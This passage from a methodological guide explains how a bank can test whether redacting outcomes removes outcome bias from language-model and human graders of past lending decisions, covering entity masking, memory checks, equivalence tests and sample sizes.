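If a bank needs to use old cases with its current judge, it can hide the company's identity, but this takes more than removing the name. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o an earnings call with the names, places, dates and numbers removed. The text still mentioned production delays, order backlogs and a network of design centers, and the model correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year.

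Mullins describes a stricter method called entity neutering, from joint work with Engelberg, Manela and Vulicevic. One language model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, and another tries to name the company. The process repeats until the second model fails. After neutering, models identified the companies in more than 500,000 financial news articles no more often than by chance.

Earnings calls are longer and more distinctive than news articles, so they are more like credit files. The table shows how often models could still name the company.

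| Study | Masking | Model that guessed | Companies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Vafa | Company name | GPT-4 | 70% |
| Sarkar and Vafa | Company name and products | GPT-4 | 61% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Entity neutering, large companies | GPT-4o | 66% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Entity neutering, small companies | GPT-4o | 31% |
| Wu and colleagues | Automatic tagging of names, dates and numbers | GPT-4o mini | 67% |
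| Wu and colleagues | Entity neutering | GPT-4o mini | 9% |

The 9 percent figure may be too low, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both the masking and the final guess. A tester should use the strongest model available to try to identify the companies, even if a cheaper one did the masking.

If a model names the company, the mask has failed, although the model may not know the result or use it. A model that can't name the company may still know something about the likely result. For example, it might recognize the industry and the year, and recall that many such firms failed soon afterwards. In *MemTrial*, hiding the dates did not remove the models' advantage in the period before their cutoffs. Dropping every file that the model identifies therefore doesn't guarantee that it knows nothing about the results of the rest.

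Masking can also remove information that a judge needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. The layoffs could signal trouble at a struggling retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology company, and after masking the two announcements look identical. In their test on credit downgrades, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's risk estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade when the model read the full text. With the two kinds of masking, this fell to 4.7 and 4.9 points. All of these calls came after the cutoff, so the removal of memorized results can't explain the drop.

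Over half of the lost accuracy arose because the model cited the same passages but judged their risk differently. Keeping either the numbers and dates or the names of companies and people recovered much more of that accuracy than keeping the places did. A credit file without figures would probably be even harder to judge, since credit decisions depend on them.

Disguising figures is therefore better than deleting them. Multiplying every amount in a file by 1.3 hides the exact revenue but preserves the ratio of debt to profit. Moving all dates by the same number of months keeps the repayment history intact, although it can put a loan in the wrong economic conditions. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, hides the company and the analyst's target price but keeps other financial forecasts.

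A tester can measure the damage from masking by applying it to files whose results came after the model's training cutoff. The model can't remember those results, so any change in its grades must have another cause, such as lost information or the removal of a famous name. Without this comparison, the effect of masking is hard to interpret. In *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), masking the names of eight banks changed estimates of their risk by about 12 to 14 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the masked estimates were better.

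Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to reduce the influence of remembered results by adjusting the model's word probabilities as it writes, instead of disguising the text. Their method cut one model's average simulated trading returns within the training period by 67 percent, while the three larger models' returns in 2025 stayed near their original levels. They tested it only on small models and five very large companies, and a bank that uses a commercial service may be unable to make these adjustments.

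### Attaching a false result to a real case

Giving the model a false outcome can show whether it relies on the file or on its memory. The tester takes real loans, some repaid and some defaulted, and writes a true and a false ending for each. Nobody appears to have published such a test for credit or investment decisions.

The closest evidence comes from language models that grade answers to factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave these models different answers to grade against in place of the correct ones. The models graded less accurately when the replacement contradicted what they had learned in training, but almost as accurately as before when it agreed. They could follow the instructions, but tended to rely on their training over the answer they were given. A model that learned of a bankruptcy in training may likewise disregard a file that reports full repayment.

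Suppose the test gives these average ratings, which are invented.

| What really happened | File reports repayment | File reports default |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Defaulted | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Ratings fall by 0.7 points when the file reports a default, whatever really happened. This is an ordinary outcome effect, which redaction might remove. For any given reported outcome, ratings are also 0.4 points lower if the loan really defaulted. Some of this difference may come from the model's memory of the real outcomes, which redaction can't remove, but some may be deserved because those loans were riskier when they were made.

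The tester can separate the two by repeating the test with disguised names and details. If the difference between real defaults and real repayments falls from 0.4 to 0.1 points, up to 0.3 points came from what the model knew about the companies. This knowledge may include their reputation when the bank made the loan, which the officer could legitimately have considered. A model trained only on text from before the loans could help show how much reputation contributed.

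If the ratings follow only the reported result, the judge either has no memory of the case or relies on the file more than on its memory. A judge that does remember the case could still use its memory when a redacted file reports no result. If the ratings follow neither the reported nor the real result, the judge may be unbiased, or it may have overlooked the ending. Asking it afterwards how the loan turned out can show which, and an answer that gives the real outcome instead of the one in the file shows that it remembers the case.

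Some judges may notice the contradiction and treat the whole file as unreliable, so very famous cases are a poor choice. The tester must also keep the altered files out of the bank's records, because a false report of a default could harm a real company.

### Invented companies as a control

A tester can check whether a model is relying on memory by including invented companies with invented results, which the model can't remember. If its ratings of the blinded files still differ depending on the hidden result, the cause must be something in the files. If the ratings differ this way only for real companies, memory is a likely cause, provided that the real and invented files are equally detailed.

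Invented companies also show how often a model reports outcomes it can't know. If the model reports remembering a default for 25 percent of the real companies that defaulted and 20 percent of the invented ones, most of its apparent memories are probably guesses. Rates of 60 percent and 2 percent would be strong evidence of real knowledge.

A model may recognize a real company from the events in its file even after the name is changed. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that separates memory from reasoning, replaces the real people, places and organizations in a document with fictional ones, and rules out both common names and slight changes to famous ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names from the letter patterns of real ones, then removes any that match databases or web searches. As the paper notes, this can't guarantee that a name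 is absent from a model's training data. For a loan file, it would also be sensible to search company registers for the new name.

### Experts who remember famous cases

Most of these checks also work for human experts, who may recognize a case such as Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, from an anonymized file. As in the guessing test, the tester has to wait until an expert has graded every file before asking which companies the files describe and what happened to them. Experts should also say when they recognized a company.

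A person's memory has no cutoff date, but a bank can give reviewers loans whose results nobody knows yet, or choose reviewers from a country where the borrower was never in the news. A reviewer who doesn't recognize a company may still remember that lenders to shopping malls did badly in a certain year. Disguised details and invented companies help for the same reasons as they do with models, and carry the same risk of removing information that the reviewer needs.

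An expert who spots a false result in one file may stop believing the others, so each person should see at most one false result, near the end, and learn afterwards that it was false. If someone recognizes a case, it is better to give it to another reviewer than to drop it, and to report how often this happened for good and bad outcomes. Dropping every recognized case can distort the findings, because spectacular failures are easier to remember than quiet repayments.

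## Measuring the remaining effect

Ratings vary by chance, so the measured outcome effect is rarely exactly zero, even when blinding is perfect. A tester has to estimate the remaining outcome bias and how much chance could have changed that estimate.

Suppose a bank writes outcome pairs for 200 loans. A language-model judge grades each version once, in a separate session, on the scale from −3 to 3. In the open condition, the good versions score 0.60 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5. In the blinded condition, the average difference is 0.06 points and the SD is 1.2. When the files contain no outcome, clearly sound decisions score 1.5 points higher than clearly unsound ones. The table summarizes these invented results in several ways.

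| Measure | Open | Blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Mean paired difference | 0.60 points | 0.06 points |
| Share of the gap between sound and unsound decisions | 40% | 4% |
| Labels that flip with the result | 28% | 11% |
| Net flips in favor of the good result | 18% | 3% |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Residual share | – | 10% |

### Points and labels

The mean paired difference is the most useful measure because it is in the units of the grading form. The tester subtracts the rating of the bad version of each loan, *B*, from the rating of the good version, *G*, and averages the differences. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of loans to another, is SD/√*n* for *n* loans. The 95 percent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from 0.39 to 0.81 in the open condition and from −0.11 to 0.23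 in the blinded condition.

An effect of 0.60 points is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, so it helps to divide it by the gap in ratings between sound and unsound decisions. In the open condition that gap is 1.5 points, so the outcome moves a rating 40 percent as far as a large difference in decision quality does. The tester should also calculate the gap from the blinded files, because redaction can remove information that raters need to judge quality. If redaction shrinks the gap to 0.5 points, a residual effect of 0.06 points is 12 percent of the smaller gap.

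A bank that uses only the labels "sound" and "unsound" also needs to know how many labels change. Suppose that in the blinded condition, the judge calls 14 of the 200 loans sound only in the good version and 8 others sound only in the bad version. The share of labels that flip is (14 + 8)/200, or 11 percent. The net share is (14 − 8)/200, or 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 8 percent.

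Some flips happen without bias, because a judge can label the same file differently on two occasions. The tester should have the judge label some files twice. If 9 percent of those labels flip, the 11 percent flip rate in the blinded condition is mostly noise.

The number of flips also depends on how close the decisions are. A small bias can flip many labels when most decisions are close calls, and none when every decision is obvious. So the flip rate applies to the bank's everyday work only if the test includes a similar share of close calls.

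### Differences in standard deviations

Researchers often divide an effect by a standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. The two common ways to do this can give very different numbers.

For paired ratings, the usual measure is

*d*<sub>z</sub> = mean difference / SD of the differences = *t*/√*n*,

where *t* is the result of a paired *t*-test. Baron and Hershey's first experiment had 20 students and a *t* of 4.04, so *d*<sub>z</sub> is 4.04/√20, or 0.90.

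For independent ratings, where different people read the two versions, the measure is

*d*<sub>s</sub> = (mean for good − mean for bad) / pooled SD of the ratings.

The pooled SD is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances, with each variance weighted by its group's size minus one. When the groups are small, *d*<sub>s</sub> is slightly too large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends multiplying *d*<sub>s</sub> by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people. With 20 people, this lowers *d*<sub>s</sub> by about 4 percent.

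If the good and bad versions have similar SDs, the tester can convert a paired effect to the scale of an independent one:

*d* = *d*<sub>z</sub> × √(2(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the correlation between the ratings of the two versions. The two measures are equal when *r* is 0.5. The online guide *Mean Differences* shows how far apart they can be. With the same means and SDs, *d*<sub>z</sub> is 1.24 when the correlation is 0.95 and only 0.31 when it is 0.05. Dividing the same difference by the SD of the ratings gives 0.43 both times.

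This can make published effects look inconsistent. In a table of Baron and Hershey's results, Aiyer and colleagues list an effect size of 0.53 for the physician's bypass decision and 0.90 for all the cases together, even though the bypass decision had the larger effect in points (0.90, compared with an average of 0.70). They calculated the first effect size from the SD of the ratings and the second from the *t*-test, and they warn readers to be careful when comparing the two.

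Even within one study, the standardized difference depends on the choice of SD. In Aiyer and colleagues' data, ratings of the physician's decision had an SD of 0.84 after a success and 1.55 after a failure. The difference of 1.36 points is 1.62 SDs when divided by the success SD, 0.88 by the failure SD and 1.10 by the pooled SD. A report should therefore give the difference in points and both SDs, along with the correlation if the ratings are paired.

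### Why these measures mislead for model judges

The SD of 100 people's ratings of a file reflects how much people disagree, while the SD of one model's 100 ratings of the same file reflects only the randomness in its answers, which is often very small. Dividing an effect by the model's SD can make a trivial effect look very large.

Suppose a model rates a loan on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings average 78 after repayment and 76 after default, with an SD of 0.5, so the standardized effect is 4. Human reviewers' ratings average 70 and 60, with an SD of 25, so their standardized effect is 0.4. The model's effect is ten times as large in SDs but a fifth as large in points. If the model gave the same answer every time, the SD would be zero and the standardized effect would be undefined.

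Saynova, Hansson and colleagues found this problem in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), where they had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At the two lowest settings, 12 effects were larger than 4 SDs, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the original studies, or in the human replication project used for comparison, was larger than 2. Most effects shrank as the temperature rose, so the size of the standardized effects depended partly on the temperature setting.

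*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which drew 200 responses to each scenario, also found that models trained to follow instructions had smaller standard deviations than human participants. Similarly low variation partly explains the very large effects that Almeida and colleagues found in 2023.

For a model judge, the effect in points and its share of the gap between sound and unsound decisions are better measures than a figure such as 4 SDs of the model's randomness, which has no practical meaning. Effects in points can also differ between models, but a bank can judge whether 2 points out of 100 matter.

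### The share of the bias that remains

The residual share is the blinded effect divided by the open effect. In the example it is 0.06/0.60, or 10 percent, so blinding removed an estimated 90 percent of the bias.

That estimate is much less precise than it sounds, because both numbers in the ratio are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated estimates, and a ratio is one of these. To use it, the tester draws 200 loans at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the residual share. The tester repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. If a loan's open difference is unrelated to its blinded difference, the range here is about −18 to 41 percent, so blinding could have removed all of the bias or only about 60 percent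 of it.

Each draw should include all the ratings of a loan, both open and blinded. Drawing individual ratings would break up the pairs.

The residual share, which is the blinded effect divided by the open effect, is unreliable when the open effect is small. If the open effect is 0.10 points and the blinded effect is 0.06, the share is 60 percent even though both effects are small. A low share can also look reassuring when the remaining bias is large, since 10 percent of a 3-point effect is still 0.3 points. The share describes how much the protocol helped, and the blinded effect in points describes how much bias is left.

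### Repeated ratings are not new cases

The tester can calculate how little a model's repeated ratings of the same loan reveal about other loans. In the example, the blinded differences have a variance of 1.2², or 1.44. Suppose that 0.64 of this comes from lasting differences between loans, and the other 0.80 from the judge giving the same file slightly different ratings each time. If the judge grades each version *K* times and the tester averages those ratings, the standard error for *n* loans is

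√((0.64 + 0.80/*K*)/*n*).

This follows from Miller's formulas for comparing two sets of scores. With 40 loans, the standard error is 0.19 for one session per version, 0.14 for five and 0.13 for fifty. More sessions can't reduce it below 0.126, because they don't add loans.

A tester who treated the 2,000 differences from 40 loans and 50 sessions as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.2/√2,000, or 0.027. That is about a fifth of the correct figure, so the confidence interval would be far too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a standard way to measure this problem, called the design effect:

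1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of ratings per case and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same case. Here ρ is 0.64/1.44, or 0.44, and *m* is 50, so the design effect is about 23. The 2,000 differences contain as much information as about 88 independent ones.

Similar cases cause the same problem. Five versions of the furniture maker's loan with different default rates share most of their text, so they should count as one group. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The good and bad versions of a loan also belong in one group, and *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) makes the equivalent point about paired experiments in economics.

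The test should run the model at the temperature the bank uses in its everyday grading. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise because, as Miller points out, it can change the average rating and increase the differences between cases. The tester should also check that the software does not store answers and reuse them. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that some custom research software does this, which would make a model look perfectly consistent.

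### Random effects for cases and raters

With human reviewers, the data are usually more complicated. Each reviewer grades many loans, and several reviewers grade each loan, but nobody sees both versions of the same one. A mixed-effects model can handle this:

rating = μ + β*x* + *c* + *r* + *Cx* + *Rx* + error.

Here *x* is ½ for a good outcome and −½ for a bad one, so β is the average outcome effect. The overall average is μ, *c* is how far a case scores above or below that average, and *r* is how generous or harsh a reviewer is. *C* and *R* allow the outcome effect to vary by case and by reviewer.

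The terms for cases and reviewers are called random effects because the model treats the cases and reviewers as samples from larger populations. The standard error of β then describes uncertainty about new loans and reviewers as well as those in the test. To analyze both conditions together, the tester can add a term for blinding and another for how much blinding changes the outcome effect.

Leaving out *C* and *R* is a common mistake. It assumes that the result affects every case and every reviewer equally, which usually makes the standard error too small. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that the effect of credibility labels on people's ratings of news headlines varied substantially from one headline to another. The result of a loan could easily matter more in some files than in others.

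If a language model is the judge, the bank usually wants to know about that model, not about language models in general. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats cases and prompt wordings as random samples but the choice of model and temperature as fixed. Repeated sessions should be grouped within each case, just as *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) groups ten simulation runs under each of 100 statements.

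If there is one model judge and every file gets the same number of sessions, the tester can skip the mixed model, average each file's sessions, and analyze one difference per loan. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that a correctly specified mixed model reproduces the results of Miller's simpler paired method. The paper's first mixed model went wrong because of the random effects, so comparing the two methods is a useful check.

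Standard methods can produce too many false positives when the panel is small. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for these methods at about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. A bank with 15 reviewers is in that range. Lin recommends using corrections for small numbers of groups, or checking whether other reasonable methods lead to the same conclusion.

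### Testing whether the effect is small enough

The blinded effect of 0.06 points is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.48). This does not show that blinding worked, because a test with very few cases would almost never produce a significant result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and most of those he checked by hand relied on a nonsignificant result.

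No test can show that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test instead asks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, Δ, and then runs two one-sided tests:

*t*<sub>L</sub> = (mean + Δ)/standard error

*t*<sub>U</sub> = (mean − Δ)/standard error.

One test checks whether the effect is above −Δ, and the other checks whether it is below Δ. Both must be significant at the 5 percent level, which in a large sample requires *t*<sub>L</sub> to be at least 1.645 and *t*<sub>U</sub> to be at most −1.645. It is easier to check whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ, which gives the same answer. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because each test leaves 5 percent at one end.

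Suppose the bank sets the margin at 0.15 points, a tenth of the gap between sound and unsound decisions. The standard error is 1.2/√200, or 0.085, so the 90 percent interval is

0.06 ± 1.645 × 0.085,

or −0.08 to 0.20. The upper end is above 0.15, so the test has not shown equivalence. In terms of the two tests, *t*<sub>L</sub> is 2.47, which is high enough, but *t*<sub>U</sub> is only −1.06 (*p* = 0.14). The true effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the bank is willing to accept.

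With 800 pairs and the same mean and SD, the standard error falls to 0.042 and the interval narrows to between −0.01 and 0.13. The interval is entirely within the margin, so the result passes. The table shows two other possible results with the same SD.

| Pairs | Mean effect | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 | No | Not shown |
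| 800 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 3,200 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 | Yes | No |

With 3,200 pairs, the tester can be confident that some bias remains and that it is smaller than the margin. A tester who looked only for a significant effect would reject the protocol after 3,200 pairs but accept it after 200, although the estimated bias is the same in both cases.

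In the last row, the whole interval is above 0.15, so we can conclude that the bias is too large. Aiyer and colleagues got a similar result when they used an equivalence test to compare their experiment with Baron and Hershey's. They set the margin at 0.21 SDs, the original effect for the patient's decision. In the analysis of all participants, the 90 percent interval ran from 0.80 to 1.06 SDs.

### Choosing the margin

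The margin is a judgment about how much bias is acceptable. A tenth of the gap in ratings between sound and unsound decisions is a reasonable starting point, because differences in quality would then affect ratings at least ten times as much as the result does. But the size of the gap depends on the reference cases. Comparing a loan with a 1 percent default risk to one with a 30 percent risk gives a larger gap, and so a looser margin, than comparing it to one with a 12 percent risk. The tester should measure the gap in a pilot study and fix the margin as a number of points before the main test.

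The bank can check whether the margin suits how it will use the ratings. With a bias of 0.15 points, loans with a 20 percent chance of default would score 0.024 points lower on average than equally sound loans with a 4 percent chance, which is probably too little to teach a model to avoid risk. But if a few ratings decide a loan officer's bonus, 0.15 points on a single default might be too much.

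Another way to set the margin is to find the smallest difference that people notice. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes an example in which people reported whether their mood had changed over several days. Among those who said it had changed "a little", mood scores had moved by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A bank could ask senior reviewers to compare pairs of lending decisions and pick out the pairs that differ slightly in quality. The average rating gap within those pairs could then serve as an upper limit for the margin.

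Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to test. With 100 people in each group and 80 percent power, that is 0.41 SDs. If ratings had an SD of 1.2 points, the margin would be about 0.5 points, or a third of the gap between sound and unsound decisions. This rule is sensible for exploratory research but bad for approving a protocol, because a bank could widen the margin by collecting fewer ratings.

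The margin should be in points. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises against margins in SDs because the observed SD then changes what counts as small. With a model judge, such a margin could be absurdly small. A margin of 0.1 SDs would be 2.5 points for the reviewers who use the 100-point scale, but only 0.05 points for the model.

The test should also have a limit on each side of zero. A one-sided test needs fewer cases, but it would pass a protocol that made raters much too generous toward defaulted loans.

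### How many cases to collect

If the true residual effect is zero, the number of pairs needed is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>)² × SD²/Δ².

*z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for a 5 percent error rate, and *z*<sub>β/2</sub> is 1.282 for an 80 percent chance of passing. With an SD of 1.2 and a margin of 0.15, this gives 8.56 × 1.44/0.0225, or about 550 pairs.

With 200 pairs, even a perfect protocol would pass only about 10 percent of the time, because the average would have to be between −0.01 and 0.01. With fewer than about 175 pairs, no average could pass.

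Few protocols are perfect, and a small remaining bias makes the test much harder to pass. These figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

| True residual effect | Pairs for an 80% chance of passing | Pairs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 690 |
| 0.03 | 650 | 870 |
| 0.06 | 1,100 | 1,520 |
| 0.09 | 2,470 | 3,430 |

If the true effect is 0.06 points, a test with 800 pairs has about a 68 percent chance of passing. The tester should choose the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until the test passes makes a bad protocol more likely to pass by luck.

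Grading each version in repeated sessions reduces the number of loans needed. With the variances used earlier and a true effect of zero, the test needs about 305 loans instead of 550 if a model judge grades each version five times, but more sessions cannot reduce this below about 244. The variances should come from a pilot with the same judge. Lin describes a case in which putting a model's low variance into a standard formula produced a sample size that was far too small, and recommends counting independent cases instead of answers.

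For people, the calculation has to include differences between reviewers. Suppose every reviewer grades one version of every case, half with good outcomes and half with bad ones. The standard error is then approximately

√(*V*<sub>C</sub>/cases + *V*<sub>R</sub>/reviewers + 4*V*<sub>E</sub>/ratings),

where *V*<sub>C</sub> and *V*<sub>R</sub> are the variances of the outcome effect across cases and reviewers, and *V*<sub>E</sub> is the variance of the remaining error. The table uses invented values of 0.09, 0.16 and 1.

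| Cases | Reviewers | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.116 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 0.073 |
| 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 0.080 |

Writing 60 more cases helps almost as much as hiring 360 more reviewers and requires far fewer ratings. With a margin of 0.15, the test can pass only if the standard error is below 0.091, so the smallest design in the table cannot show equivalence.

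The open condition needs far less data than the blinded one, because the tester only has to detect an effect that is probably large. If the true effect is 0.60 points and ratings have an SD of 1.5, about 100 people per version, reading one file each, give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Showing equivalence in the blinded condition, with one file per person and an SD of 1.2, would take about 1,100 people per version, but blinded reviewers can each grade many files, so fewer would be needed.

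### When opposite effects cancel out

Suppose the 800 blinded pairs with an average effect of 0.06 points consist of 400 loans and 400 investments.

| Type of case | Mean effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Investments | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| All cases | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |

The combined result passes, but the separate estimates for loans and investments are both outside the margin. Perhaps the redactors left traces of defaults in the loan files. In the investment files, they may have deleted more pages when the investment lost money, including some that revealed weaknesses in the original analysis, which would make the losing investments look better than they should.

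The tester should decide beforehand which types of cases matter and report the effect for each. If the protocol has to pass for every type, each type needs enough cases for its own equivalence test. A protocol with an 80 percent chance of passing each of two independent tests has only a 64 percent chance of passing both, so the tester may want more cases of each type than a single test would need.

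Effects can also vary within a type. In the earlier example, the lasting differences between loans had a variance of 0.64, or an SD of 0.8 points. If they follow a bell curve around zero, about 85 percent of the loans have a difference larger than 0.15 points in either direction. Not all of that is outcome bias, because one version may have a better-written summary. To find out how much comes from the writing, the tester can have several people write summaries for the same loan and result, and compare the ratings of those files.

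Like Loewenfeld's principals, reviewers can differ just as much, but each reviewer's outcome effect is hard to measure. If a reviewer grades ten decisions with good outcomes and ten with bad outcomes, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of that reviewer's effect is about 0.45 points. A reviewer with no bias could easily show an effect of half a point, so the bank would need many more ratings before concluding that any particular reviewer is biased.

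## Deciding whether the protocol passed

A tester should write the rule for passing before collecting any ratings. The limits below suit the running example, which has ratings from −3 to 3, a gap of 1.5 points between sound and unsound decisions, and a margin of 0.15 points. The protocol passes only if it meets all four conditions.

- In the open groups, the outcome effect is clearly larger than the margin. Its 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above 0.15 points.
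- In the blinded groups, the 90 percent interval for the outcome effect lies between −0.15 and 0.15 points for every type of case.
- Blinded raters can't guess the results better than ex ante information allows. The 90 percent interval for the difference in their guesses, minus any ex ante benchmark, lies between −10 and 10 percentage points. A language-model judge must also pass the memory checks.
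- Blinded raters still rate sound decisions at least 1.2 points above unsound ones, even at the low end of the 90 percent interval. That is 80 percent of the original gap.

If an interval crosses its limit, the result is inconclusive, and the bank needs a larger test with new cases. The tester doesn't have to correct for running several tests, because each added condition can only make a wrong pass less likely. Each condition also makes a deserved pass less likely, so the tester may need more cases.

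The open groups show whether the test can detect a difference. The US drug regulator (FDA) calls this ability assay sensitivity in its guidance on clinical trials, where it also warns that researchers have less incentive to be careful when they hope to find no difference. Raters who skim the files make every difference smaller, which makes a bad protocol more likely to pass.

PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans before researchers have their results, asks for similar safeguards. Its reviewers check whether a plan includes positive controls and avoids scores that bunch at one end of the scale.

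### What the results can mean

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome effect even in the open groups | The test is insensitive, or these raters are unbiased | Check that raters noticed the endings, then try the files on raters known to be biased |
| Small blinded effect, but raters guess the results | The files leak, but the ratings don't yet reflect it | Remove the traces and test again with new cases |
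| Clear blinded effect, but raters can't guess the results | Wording or tone affects ratings without revealing the result | Replace later summaries with those from the day of approval |
| No blinded effect, and sound and unsound decisions get similar ratings | Redaction removed too much, or the raters can't judge quality | Compare ratings of the no-outcome baseline before and after redaction |
| Blinded interval partly outside the margin | There are too few cases to tell | Run a larger test |

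A leak that doesn't affect the ratings still matters because later raters may use it. A stronger language model might connect a collections employee's name with a default even if the current judge doesn't. For the same reason, a cautious bank would also fail a protocol if a text classifier can predict the results of outcome pairs from the blinded files.

A result could change ratings even when nobody can guess it. Suppose a slanted summary makes a rater put the furniture maker's risk of default at 8 percent instead of 4. The rater will guess "repaid" either way but may give the approval a lower grade. Asking raters for a probability instead of a guess can reveal the change.

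In a parallel from hiring research, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studied how subtle cultural hints in anonymized résumés bias 18 language models. Asking the models for reasons didn't help. When the models scored and shortlisted candidates, asking for reasons raised the average disparity between groups from 0.063 to 0.072.

Raters who can't judge quality are easy to mistake for unbiased ones. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms on résumés and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Wu and colleagues warn that researchers who anonymize financial texts may similarly mistake lost information for successful removal of bias.

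If redaction is the problem, a measure from Wu and colleagues can help find the worst files. The tester puts the grades before redaction (*R*) and after it (*A*) on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculates

gap = |*A*/ρ − *R*|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of grades. In their credit data, anonymized texts with larger gaps gave less accurate predictions of downgrades. A bank can calculate the gap for its no-outcome baseline files without knowing how any loan ended.

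### Two invented reports

Suppose two banks apply the same rule. Bank A tests 800 outcome pairs and Bank B tests 400, each with its own language-model judge.

| Measure | Limit | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open effect, 95% interval | Above 0.15 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Blinded effect, 90% interval | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Difference in guesses, 90% interval | −10 to 10 points | −2 to 6 points | −5 to 7 points |
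| Blinded gap between sound and unsound, 90% interval | At least 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Bank A's protocol passes. Its separate intervals for loans (−0.06 to 0.14) and investments (−0.08 to 0.12) are also within the margin, and its judge showed no sign of having memorized the cases. The bank can't say that no bias remains, because a bias of 0.10 points is still plausible.

Bank B's protocol had almost no outcome effect to remove. With unredacted files, the effect was only 0.10 points, small enough to pass the same equivalence test that was applied to the blinded files. Bank B's summary sounds better because it reports that blinding cut the effect to 0.01 points and that the remaining effect is equivalent to zero (*p* < 0.001). The summary also calls this a 90 percent reduction, which is arithmetically correct.

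The judge's ratings of the reference cases explain why. On average, it rated sound approvals 2.1 points and unsound ones 1.8, with or without redaction. A judge that approves of nearly everything will show little outcome bias, and its ratings vary so little that the confidence intervals will also be narrow. Bank B has to fix or replace its judge before it can test the protocol.

A real judge behaved much like this after an update. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, and its separation of clean from flawed proposals fell to 0.24, from 0.73 for version 3.1. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, so its explanations would have looked normal. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in its scores,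 which suggests that Bank B should try a different grading form first.

### How far a pass extends

Bank A's pass applies only to the judge, prompt, redaction procedure and kinds of files it tested. Longer and messier files may produce a bias that didn't appear in short cases. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that four open models showed less than 2 percent bias in simple hiring prompts that told them to avoid bias. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and culture, the same models became substantially biased under the same instructions. Differences in interview rates varied with the model, the company details and the instruction, and reached 15 percent.

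Constructed cases can also exaggerate a problem. When Zhang and Yang compared two generations of Google's Gemma, the newer one was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially chosen proposals but by only 0.11 on a broader set. The test should therefore include full-length files in the bank's usual format, and the bank should keep running guessing tests on samples of real files after the protocol passes.

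Passing with invented companies also doesn't show that blinding works for famous failures, because the judge may remember what happened. Outcome pairs are especially bad at revealing this problem. A judge that remembers Enron's collapse may mark down both blinded versions of a loan to Enron equally, leaving no difference between them. For famous cases, the bank needs to check what the judge remembers and compare the results with those for disguised versions, or it can leave these cases out of the labeled data.

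### When the labels become a reward

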